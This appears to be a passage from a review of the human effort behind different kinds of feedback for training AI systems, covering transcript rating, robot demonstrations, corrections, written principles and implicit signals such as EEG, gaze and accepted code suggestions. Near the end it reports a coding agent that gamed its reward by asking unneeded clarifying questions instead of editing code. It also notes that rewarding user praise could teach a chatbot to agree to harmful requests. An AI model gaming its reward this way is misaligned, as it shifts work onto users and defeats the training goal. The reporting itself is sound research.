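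Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface. Some said it made complicated comparisons easier because they no longer had to pick out the important points in their heads. Others found the extra information distracting when the question was simple. One participant warned that a rater who looks only at separate claims may lose the overall impression, and Shi and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. On this evidence, splitting answers into claims makes raters somewhat more accurate, but it is less clear that it reduces their total effort.

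### Transcripts of AI agents

The longest things raters now judge are transcripts of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by searching, writing code and using other software. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents at work. Most needed an hour or more to make sense of a run. One researcher's runs lasted only 5 to 30 minutes but took 30 minutes to an hour to understand. Those whose agents sometimes ran for more than 19 hours needed at least two hours.

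Some of this effort comes from the way software presents the transcript. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done. Participants took 145 seconds per question and got 80% right with a standard viewer, compared with 90 seconds and 93% with a new viewer that separated types of action and added a timeline. They also reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration with the new viewer. Suh and colleagues tested a display that arranges an agent's decisions as a branching tree, and their 14 participants reported a substantially lower workload than with an ordinary chat window.

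Both teams tested their own designs on small groups. Zhao and colleagues' questions were about finding information, such as how long the agent had spent on part of the task. A clear display helps a person take in the transcript, but she still has to decide whether the agent made good choices.

Deciding whether a run succeeded appears to be much easier than finding out why it failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, and they agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. Two annotators named the same step in only 40% of cases, and they were more than 20 steps apart in 38%. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed only moderately, even though they had strict rules about what counted as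 an error and had to cite evidence for each one.

These studies involved different agents and annotators, and agreement is not a direct measure of effort. Agreement by chance is also more likely with two possible answers than with a hundred steps to choose from. There may also be no single right step to blame. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 agent transcripts, and experts found an average of 5.7 errors in each, so two careful people could reasonably blame different steps. Still, the results fit the lunar lander experiment, in which people found it harder to mark part of a flight than to judge the whole.

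An AI model can reduce the searching by proposing the faults. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this method on 1,794 transcripts with more than 63,000 steps, far too many to label by hand from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels and listed its evidence, then two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Their agreement was high (0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but both had started from the same draft, which could have led them to the same mistakes. They also still had to read each transcript in full. Checking only the suggested steps would take much less effort, because it is close to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it would miss any fault that the model had missed.

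## The effort of producing: demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

Someone who judges an answer only has to recognise whether it is good, while someone who produces one has to come up with it. When the robot's owner compares two videos of it loading the dishwasher, she is shown both ways of doing the job. If she demonstrates the job herself, she has to imagine a well-loaded dishwasher, work out which dishes go in first, and carry out the plan, often through a robot arm that moves differently from her own.

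| Kind of feedback | What the person produces | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A whole run of the task, or a whole model answer | Do the task, and work the controls |
| Correction | A replacement for the part that is wrong | Find the fault and know the remedy |
| Description | A rule, principle or critique in words | Say what matters, precisely enough for software to act on |

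Producing usually takes longer than comparing. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage, then either 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries. In total, a summary took 6.5 minutes and a comparison took 4. When people made three comparisons of the same passage in a row, they only had to read it once, so each comparison took about 2.3 minutes, including its share of the reading time.

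### Knowing what to do and working the controls

A demonstration can be hard because the person doesn't know how to do the task, or because the controls are awkward. Researchers can separate these two causes by keeping the task the same and changing the controls. Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, asked 24 people to stack foam blocks and large Lego blocks using four input methods: their own hand, tongs fitted with sensors, a robot arm that they pushed into position (kinesthetic guidance), and a hand-held controller whose movements the robot copied from a distance (teleoperation).

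| Method | Time for both stacks | Raw NASA-TLX (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Own hand | 44 seconds | 17 |
| Tongs | 73 seconds | 24 |
| Guiding the robot arm | 319 seconds | 48 |
| Teleoperation | 715 seconds | 64 |

In the samples that Babaei and colleagues cite, stacking blocks by hand scored barely higher for workload than waiting did. Knowing what to do therefore took these participants almost no effort, and most of the workload of the two robot methods came from controlling the robot. Participants found guiding the arm physically strenuous and teleoperation mentally demanding. Praveena and colleagues suggest that teleoperators had to keep working out how their movements corresponded to the robot's.

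*Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with a drawing task. The 24 participants joined dots on a whiteboard, either with a hand-held marker that cameras tracked or by pushing a robot arm that held a marker. Drawing with the hand-held marker was about eight times faster on average, involved half the workload and produced straighter lines.

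Demonstrating by hand isn't always best, because a robot can't necessarily copy what a hand does. Many of the people who stacked blocks by hand turned a block over within their fingers, which a simple two-finger gripper cannot do. With the tongs, they turned the whole arm, as the robot would have to. The tongs were a little more work for the person, but the demonstrations were much easier for the robot to learn from.

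Both experiments also used tasks that any adult can do. For a task such as tying a surgical knot or proving a theorem, most of the effort would go into working out what to do, so better controls would save little of it.

### Trading mental effort for physical effort

Some interfaces reduce mental effort by adding physical effort. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for demonstrating tasks to a robot with a many-jointed hand. The operator drags the robot arm by a handle with one hand, while a webcam films the fingers of the other hand and the robot's fingers copy them. Ten people tried this system and two teleoperation systems: TeleDex, in which a hand-held device steers the arm, and AnyTeleop, in which a camera tracks the operator's arm. The five tasks included pulling a block out of a Jenga tower and unplugging a USB connector. All three systems used the same robot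 and finger tracking.

On an adapted version of the raw NASA-TLX, DexDirect scored 2.01, compared with 3.08 for TeleDex and 3.81 for AnyTeleop. Mental demand was much lower for DexDirect than for TeleDex (1.77 against 3.19), and so was frustration. DexDirect did worse only on physical demand, at 3.23 against 2.72 for TeleDex and 2.62 for AnyTeleop.

Part of the difference probably reflects how often people failed. In the same amount of time, they completed 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. Nobody managed to wipe the whiteboard or type on the keyboard with AnyTeleop. Kim and colleagues also note that, unlike the other systems, DexDirect has no delay, lets the operator feel contact through the handle and doesn't require the operator's movements to be converted into the robot's. The experiment can't show which of these differences reduced mental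 effort.

The joystick in the comparison by Vanc and colleagues had the opposite effect, reducing physical effort but increasing mental effort. After each demonstration, the robot replayed the recorded movement, and the researchers checked whether it worked.

| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 17 s, 88% success | 26 s, 99% | 38 s, 93% |
| Touching a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
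| Wrapping a cable | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

Wrapping the cable took only about 40% longer than picking up the peg when people guided the arm by hand, but two and a half times as long with the joystick. A joystick user has to split each movement into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button does what. This is manageable for the peg, which the robot grasps from above, and the joystick had the best success rate on that task. It becomes slow when the gripper has to move and turn continuously. Awkward controls therefore add more effort as the movement gets harder.

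Vanc and colleagues observed that, with every interface, the people whose demonstrations worked seemed to plan the whole task before moving the robot, while those who hesitated or kept readjusting the gripper did worse. The study had only eight participants, so this is an impression rather than a measurement.

A method that is easy to learn may not be the one people prefer for collecting a lot of data. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had 12 students try kinesthetic guidance and two forms of teleoperation, a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse (a desktop device for steering in three dimensions). Students needed less practice with guidance and preferred it for controlling the robot, but they preferred teleoperation for large-scale data collection, perhaps because pushing the robot's arm around becomes tiring.

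### The same controls on different tasks

The load also varies with the task, even when the controls stay the same. An early large example comes from RoboTurk, a system for demonstrating tasks to real robots over the internet. The operator watches the robot on video and steers its arm by moving a smartphone through the air. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 people recorded 111 hours of demonstrations in a week. They had the robot find certain objects in a cluttered bin, build the tallest tower it could from cups and bowls, or spread out crumpled laundry. Afterwards they rated each task on the six 21-point NASA-TLX scales, and the researchers added up the average scores.

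| Scale | Object search | Tower | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Physical demand | 11.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time pressure | 6.0 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Performance (higher = worse) | 6.3 | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Effort | 10.8 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Frustration | 7.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| **Total** | **53.9** | **76.9** | **51.5** |

The tower scored 23 points higher than the search for total demand, but only one of those points comes from mental demand. Most of the gap comes from time pressure, frustration and dissatisfaction with the result. The search ends when the objects are in their box, whereas people can keep making a tower taller, and most used the full five minutes. The search and the laundry have almost the same total, but the search scored about three points higher for mental demand.

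People finished the search and laundry tasks faster as they gained experience. They didn't move the phone more vigorously, but they turned it more, which suggests that they were learning finer control of the arm.

Long tasks add to the effort because the teacher has to remember the next steps while performing the current one. Dividing the task into segments should make this easier. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, tested this with 16 people who taught a robot arm to restock a supermarket shelf. The robot had to lift a carton out of a box from above, put it down, grip it again from the side and place it on the shelf. Participants guided the arm through the whole task in one go and also in segments, choosing where each segment ended.

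Mental demand did not differ significantly between the two methods (*p* = 0.42), though with only 16 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. Physical demand was lower when people taught the task whole, and time pressure was lower when they taught it in segments. Dividing the task may have created about as much thinking as it saved. Three participants found it hard to decide where a segment should end, while five said that teaching in steps came naturally. One said they no longer had to optimise the whole task at once. Eight participants preferred segments, six preferred teaching the task whole, and two liked both.

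### Corrections

To correct a fault, a person first has to find it, as they would to mark it. People in the lunar lander experiment found marking faults harder than demonstrating. The person correcting also has to supply the right version, but they can keep everything that was already good.

Several researchers have tried to spare people the work of writing corrections. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) compared corrections by junior professional translators with simple markings of the wrong words, and presented marking as a way to reduce the effort considerably. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that editing by hand "often imposes a high cognitive load", though they did not measure that load. They have a language model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked.

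A small correction to a robot can easily grow into a large one. In the restocking study, the robot replayed what it had learned, and the teacher could grab the arm when it went off course, nudge it back and let go. The software needed only the nudge, but people found it difficult to judge when to start and stop, and many held on to the arm until the end of the task, which turned the correction into another demonstration. Teaching in segments reduced this problem because a person could redo one step and keep the earlier ones. Deciding when to step in during a run is also a burden of volunteered feedback in general.

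Text is easier to correct in small pieces. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. A tool by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, uses this for corrections:

1. The annotator reads the model's answer up to the first token that is wrong.
2. The tool shows the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. The annotator clicks on a better one, or types a replacement if none fits.
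3. The tool deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there.
4. The annotator reads on from the same place and repeats the process until the answer is acceptable.

Suppose a description of a geometric figure calls a trapezoid a parallelogram and then discusses its two pairs of parallel sides. Someone who edits the text by hand has to repair every sentence that depends on the mistake. With onPanda, the annotator changes one word, and the model usually writes a continuation that fits the correction.

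Yang, Liu and colleagues compared onPanda with two existing annotation tools on 21 image-description tasks. Annotators edited a model's answer by hand in POTATO and ranked four answers in Argilla.

| Tool | What the annotator does | Median time | Mean time | Workload (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| onPanda | Corrects single tokens | 330 s | 516 s | 3.1 |
| Argilla | Ranks four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 5.4 |
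| POTATO | Edits the answer by hand | 681 s | 711 s | 6.8 |

Only three annotators filled in the workload questionnaire, and they worked for the institution that developed onPanda, although they had not built it themselves. Three people's responses cannot establish that one kind of feedback is easier than another, but at most suggest why it might be. One annotator said ranking meant keeping a very long context in mind, whereas onPanda showed progress straight away. The differences in ratings may also come from the tools' different interfaces.

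Much more data comes from everyday use, in which annotators have made about 388,000 token corrections. In the finished answers, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens, annotators picked 2.1% from the list of candidates, and they typed 0.9% by hand. These percentages understate the annotators' effort because they leave out reading. In the image tasks, an acceptable answer averaged about 210 tokens, and the annotator had to read all of them to find the one or two that needed replacing. About half of those answers needed no correction, which also lowers the average number of corrections.

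The method depends on errors being rare. In work on AI agents, where the models were less polished, sessions averaged 8.6 corrections and had a median length of 31 minutes, compared with 2.3 corrections and under two minutes for images. Agent sessions are much longer even without corrections, so corrections explain only part of the difference in length.

The tool colours each token by its probability, and one annotator found that checking the unlikely tokens first was faster. But an annotator who relies on this could overlook mistakes in tokens to which the model gave a high probability.

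### Descriptions

A description can be a comment on one action, such as "you put the glasses too close to the edge", or a rule for cases the person has not yet seen. A rule takes more work because the person has to identify what was wrong in this case, decide which other cases the lesson applies to, and find wording that the software will process correctly.

*ConstitutionMaker* (2023) asked 14 employees of a technology company to write principles to steer two chatbots, one for planning holidays and one for planning meals. When they wrote without help, their average agreement that they had to work very hard mentally to think of and write the principles was 5.2 out of 7. Participants could usually tell at once whether they liked an answer, but struggled to say why.

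The full version of the tool did much of that work for them. It showed three answers, suggested reasons for liking or disliking each one, and turned the chosen reason into a principle. Mental demand fell to 3.0, and people wrote 6.8 principles per chatbot instead of 4.4. They took a suggested reason in 37 of 40 cases when praising an answer, but wrote their own in 20 of 28 cases when criticising one. People may readily accept a plausible compliment but need a complaint to identify the right fault. However, choosing from a list is closer to judging than to describing, and a person may accept a reason that was not really their own.

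That study did not compare descriptions with other kinds of feedback. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed experienced annotators as they compared summaries of Reddit posts, wrote critiques of them, or wrote ideal summaries.

| Task | Average time | Average length of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries | 62 seconds | – |
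| Writing a critique | 183 seconds | 20 tokens |
| Writing an ideal summary | 196 seconds | 41 tokens |

A critique took three times as long as a comparison and nearly as long as writing a summary from scratch. It was only half the length of a summary, so typing can't have taken most of the time. The critic has to read the post, find what the summary leaves out or gets wrong, and choose the fault that matters most. Scheurer and colleagues remark that criticising is usually easier than doing the task oneself, but here the critique was only 13 seconds faster than the summary.

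*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) found the opposite. People watched videos of a robot designed to assist users with paralysis and gave feedback by filling in a questionnaire, comparing pairs of behaviours, and saying or typing whatever they thought. Free comments scored substantially lower than comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale. However, the study measured whole sessions, and the researchers had to stop the comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. A single comment may well take more thought than a single comparison, but a session can still be easier if a few comments replace a long series of comparisons.

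The claim that descriptions are among the most demanding kinds of feedback has some support, but it groups together very different tasks. Commenting on what a robot has just done is much easier than writing a principle for every future conversation. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) offers similar evidence. Participants had 15 minutes to build a filter for content they did not want to see, by labelling examples, writing keyword rules or writing a prompt for a language model. Many found it more mentally demanding to make existing rules or prompts more specific, and as they went on they tended to add new categories of unwanted content instead. Their filters caught more of the unwanted content but did not get better at leaving acceptable content alone.

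How much a description achieves also depends on what the software can already interpret. Prompts produced good filters faster than labelled examples did. But in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a much older experiment on finding noun phrases in text, systems that learned from labelled sentences did better than systems built from hand-written rules after the same amount of human time. Their lead was statistically significant up to at least two and a half hours. Rules for that older software had to spell out every pattern, whereas a person prompting a language model can leave out most of the detail because the model can already roughly interpret a phrase like "insults about someone's appearance".

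### When producing is cheaper than judging

Producing can be easier than judging if the person already has the skill. Someone fluent in French can translate "Where is the station?" faster than they can rank four translations of it. Someone who knows no French can't usefully do either, but people can judge the results of many tasks they can't do themselves. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the soup is too salty, but asking them for a demonstration would be a poor use of their effort.

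Demonstrating is also easier when there are few possible actions at each moment. The simulated lander had only four keys, and people did not find it significantly harder to fly than to judge. The operator of a robot arm with a jointed hand, however, has to control the position and angle of the wrist and the bend of every finger at once. Good controls can make this easier, as DexDirect did by letting people steer the arm directly.

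Correcting an answer is most worthwhile when it is already nearly right. Ranking four answers in Argilla took about the same median time as correcting one in onPanda, but ranking cannot improve an answer. On 10 of the 21 image tasks, none of the four answers was good enough to use. Total ranking time therefore came to about 22 minutes for each of the 11 usable answers, compared with under 9 minutes in onPanda, where annotators kept correcting until the answer was acceptable. The rankings can still be used to train a reward model, so this is a disadvantage only when the aim is to obtain good answers. The method of correction also matters, since the median time to edit the same answers by hand was twice that for ranking.

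## Implicit feedback: what it spares the person and what it costs elsewhere

With implicit feedback, software turns a person's reaction into a judgement. Suppose the household robot puts a wet glass on a wooden shelf and its owner reacts. A sensor or a log records the reaction, and a decoder, a model trained to interpret such recordings, estimates whether she disapproved. A formula then converts the estimate into a reward.

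| Step | Brain signals | Visible reactions | Traces of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A robot reaches for the wrong object | A chatbot gives two answers | A coding assistant suggests a line |
| Reaction | The observer's brain registers an error | The reader lingers on one answer | The programmer accepts or ignores it |
| Record | Electrodes on the scalp | Webcam and mouse log | The editor's log |
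| Decoder | Estimates the probability of an error | Predicts which answer the reader prefers | Often a simple rule, such as "accepted means good" |
| Reward | Higher when an error is less likely | Higher for the preferred answer | Positive if accepted, negative if rejected |

The person only has to react. She doesn't have to think about the later steps, but someone has to build them, and a mistake in any of them introduces an error into the reward.

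### Error-related potentials

An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person perceives a mistake, including one made by a robot. The person doesn't have to decide to produce it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes in a cap, along with other brain activity and interference from movement. Researchers therefore need to train a classifier to detect it, using recordings in which they already know when the robot went wrong.

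*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot behave in unexpected ways. The recordings came from a 32-electrode cap that took 1,000 readings a second. The researchers kept only the frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, cut the recordings into two-second segments and labelled each segment as error or no error. They then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a segment contained an error-related potential, testing it on each participant after training it on the other eleven. The network was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most participants and barely better than chance for a few.

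The reward was simply

*r* = 1 − *p*,

which the researchers combined with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions. In a second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centred the brain signal on zero and gave it an adjustable weight α:

*r*<sub>total</sub> = *r*<sub>task</sub> + α(0.5 − *p*).

If the decoder gives an 80% probability that the observer saw a mistake, the first formula gives 0.2 and the second gives −0.3, or −0.09 after applying a weight of 0.3. At a probability of 50% (*p* = 0.5), the second formula adds nothing. The brain terms differ by a constant 0.5 per step, so if every run has the same length and the weights match, both formulas favour the same behaviour. But if a run ends when the robot succeeds, the first formula rewards the robot for every extra step and could teach it to delay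 finishing.

### What the robots learned

Both teams trained a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. In the first study, an arm that received rewards only for success and collisions never learned the task. By the last third of training, the arm with the EEG signal succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed reward that engineers had designed by hand. In the second study, the arm without brain signals managed 22%, and the benefit of adding them depended on the weight:

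| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |

Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious, though the arm did have the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5. But Kim, Shin and Lee tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and got their best results at 0.7. The studies used different formulas and training lengths, and success rates varied widely between runs, so neither best value is likely to carry over to another robot. Someone has to tune the weight and retrain the robot for each value they try.

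No one watched the robot learn in either study. The software replayed old recordings as if they were live reactions to the simulated arm. Both papers describe the replayed signals as aligned in time, but they don't explain how the software matched a reaction to one robot's mistake with an action by another. The studies are decent evidence that a fairly inaccurate brain decoder can speed up training, but they can't show that a person could keep supplying the signal. The first study trained each arm for 150,000 steps. If each step needed its own two-second segment of EEG, an observer would have to watch each arm for 83 hours. Overlapping segments or feedback on a sample of steps would shorten this, but neither study tested how much a robot could learn in the time a person would tolerate watching it.

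### Blood flow instead of electricity

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal arrives five to seven seconds late.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They trained decoders to tell good behaviour from bad and measured them by F1, a score that counts both false alarms and misses, with chance at 0.50. Decoders averaged 0.67 when the training data included other recordings of the same people. For people they had not been trained on, they scored between 0.44 and 0.54, which is close to chance. Adding about a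 fifth of the new person's data raised this to between 0.52 and 0.57, so a short calibration helped, but the decoders were still poor. Decoders trained on only one person reached 0.79 for that person but failed on everyone else.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube. These recordings were also old, but each reading was paired with the robot action the person had watched or controlled, and the arm learned from those same actions. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made almost no difference. The arm learned faster when the researchers added the signal to its Q-values, which are its running estimates of how much reward an action will eventually lead to. The gain shrank when they deliberately corrupted the decoder's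 output.

Even if the decoder in this experiment had predicted every training label correctly, it might have missed what people thought, because the labels came from software that compared each action with those of a near-optimal robot. Training the decoder to predict these labels from brain activity assumed that the person would agree with them. This works for picking up a cube, but it would not work for learning a personal preference, such as where an owner likes her cups.

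### Faces, gestures and gaze

A camera is cheaper than an EEG cap, and it can record reactions that people show without being asked. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues describe earlier systems that decoded facial expressions and gestures while a robot or game character was acting, including one that treated "happy" as a positive reward and "sad" as a negative one. But expressions are ambiguous. A robot's owner may laugh when it drops a cake, or frown because she has just read an email. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues also note that some of these systems require people to adjust their expressions consciously so that the software can read them. Making an expression deliberately takes about as much thought as pressing a button, and the expression is harder to decode.

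Gaze and mouse movements are less expressive, but people produce them whenever they read a chatbot's answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected both from 59 online workers who asked chatbots about topics of their choice. Software used an ordinary webcam to estimate where each person was looking, and recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. In about half of the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side.

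Reward models that saw only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that also used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. Training eight language models with its predictions improved their answers nearly three times as much as training them with a text-only reward model. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. With short answers, the mouse often doesn't move, and gaze data is more useful.

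The 64% may be slightly too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. The setting also differed from ordinary chatbot use. People had to calibrate the webcam at the start of each session, keeping their heads inside a green box, and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. They also rated the answers as they went, which may have made them read more carefully than someone looking for a recipe would.

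The decoder needed those ratings to learn what a lingering gaze or mouse meant. EEG decoders also need labelled errors, so implicit feedback still requires explicit labels. It can save effort overall if the decoder works for many people after a modest amount of labelling, but the fNIRS results show this isn't guaranteed.

### Follow-up messages

Chatbot logs contain reactions from people who were not taking part in a study. These reactions are an attractive source of feedback because only about 1–3% of users volunteer a rating, according to a figure that Chang and colleagues cite. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotators read 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained some feedback on the previous answer. A language model detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

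The feedback was also an inconsistent guide to quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that some users praised a chatbot for agreeing to a harmful request, so a system that rewards praise would learn to agree to such requests more often. The study also trained a small model, Vicuna, on poor answers that a stronger model had rewritten based on users' complaints. Vicuna's score on a benchmark of short questions rose from 6.09 to as much as 6.86, but its score on a benchmark of longer, more complex requests fell from 26.0 to about 24. Training it on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen requests, without using feedback, raised the score on the second benchmark to about 29.

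Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got more encouraging results by letting the language model act as its own decoder. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes but adds an explanation, and the user objects. The training software shows the model the original request together with the objection and recalculates how likely each token of its answer would have been. For the *i*-th token *y<sub>i</sub>*, the learning signal is

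*A<sub>i</sub>* = log [ π(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *o*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) / π(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) ],

where π is the model's probability, *x* the conversation so far, *o* the follow-up message and *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> the earlier tokens of the answer. If the objection cuts the probability of the first unwanted word from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely next time. The "yes" keeps its high probability and needs no correction.

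Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, though usually by only one to three percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general answer quality and lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. These results show that follow-up messages can be useful, but the conversations had no ratings, so the study could not test whether ratings of the same answers would have been more useful. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, reports one direct comparison, from machine translation, in which implicit signals worked better than star ratings.

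Kongsilp's experiments show that polite users can badly mislead a decoder, which infers from their reactions whether an AI's attempt succeeded. A small language model shopped for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that the decoder classified as successful. One version of the decoder classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as praise with more than 90% confidence. A later version still mistook polite resignation for success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five models performed for two weeks nearly as well as if they had known the true outcomes. They then slowly declined because the stricter decoder accepted few examples.

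Checking for a clear verdict did not help when users had the facts wrong. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The decoder interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the examples it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. A real user who trusts a wrong medical answer would cause the same problem, although she might also rate the answer highly if asked.

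### Accepted suggestions and kept edits

Programmers who use coding assistants produce a steady supply of feedback, because they have to accept or ignore each suggestion in order to get on with their work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains its code-completion model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

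0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers with the same opportunities would have accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. Here, implicit feedback took no extra effort and probably saved some.

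Acceptance is a loose measure of quality. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, since the programmer can hardly have read the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that the developer's and the project's past acceptance habits helped distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) raised acceptance from 18.4% to 34.2% with a filter based only on behaviour such as typing speed, not on the code. So a good suggestion may go unused because it appears at a bad moment.

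Missing reactions are harder still to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copied chatbot answer with the equation

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*,

where *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, *T* is 1 if the user was inclined to act on it, and *Y* is 1 only if both are. Imagine that users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational ones, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only a twentieth of the conversational ones. The log shows copying rates of 40% and 4%. A system that counts every uncopied answer as bad would conclude that the conversational answers are ten times worse.

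Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating both the preference and the inclination to act. They prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right. Whether they are right is hard to check in a real log because neither quantity is visible. In their experiments, they knew the true preferences because they had created the "implicit" data by hiding some of the labels in explicit data sets.

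An AI system can also learn to manipulate the implicit feedback it is trained on. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, trained Cursor's coding agent on signals that included whether users kept its edits and whether they sent dissatisfied messages. In a live comparison, users kept the retrained agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But at one stage the agent had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. If this had continued, users would have had to answer unnecessary questions, although the reward was meant to spare them the work of giving feedback. The company noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

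### How many weak signals equal one button press

Suppose a decoder is right 70% of the time and a deliberate button press is right 95% of the time. One way to make up for the weaker signal is to collect several readings of the same behaviour and take a majority vote. With three readings, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

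For any odd number of readings *n*, the probability that most are right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* readings are right.

| Readings | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% |
| 13 | 93.8% |
| 15 | 94.999% |
| 17 | 96.0% |

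Fifteen readings match the button for practical purposes, and 17 beat it. The number needed depends heavily on the decoder's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, seven readings are enough, while at 60% it takes about 65.

With EEG, fifteen two-second readings take half a minute of watching, and the robot has to repeat the same action fifteen times. Pressing a button once may well be less work. The calculation also assumes the errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the cap fits badly or the wearer's brain response is unusually weak, the decoder may make the same mistake every time, in which case more readings won't help.

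The decoder's flags are also less reliable when mistakes are rare. If 5 of a robot's 100 actions are wrong and the decoder is 70% accurate on both good and bad actions, it will flag 3.5 of the mistakes and 28.5 of the good actions on average, so only about one flag in nine will be correct.

A reward model can do some of the averaging across similar situations, so nobody needs to repeat each action exactly, but it still needs a lot of data. Cursor's code-completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, yet Jackson and colleagues report that training the coding agent on user reactions is noisy and needs large batches. A company with that many users can collect enough data to learn from weak signals, but a household robot with one owner can't.

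### Attention, timing and being watched

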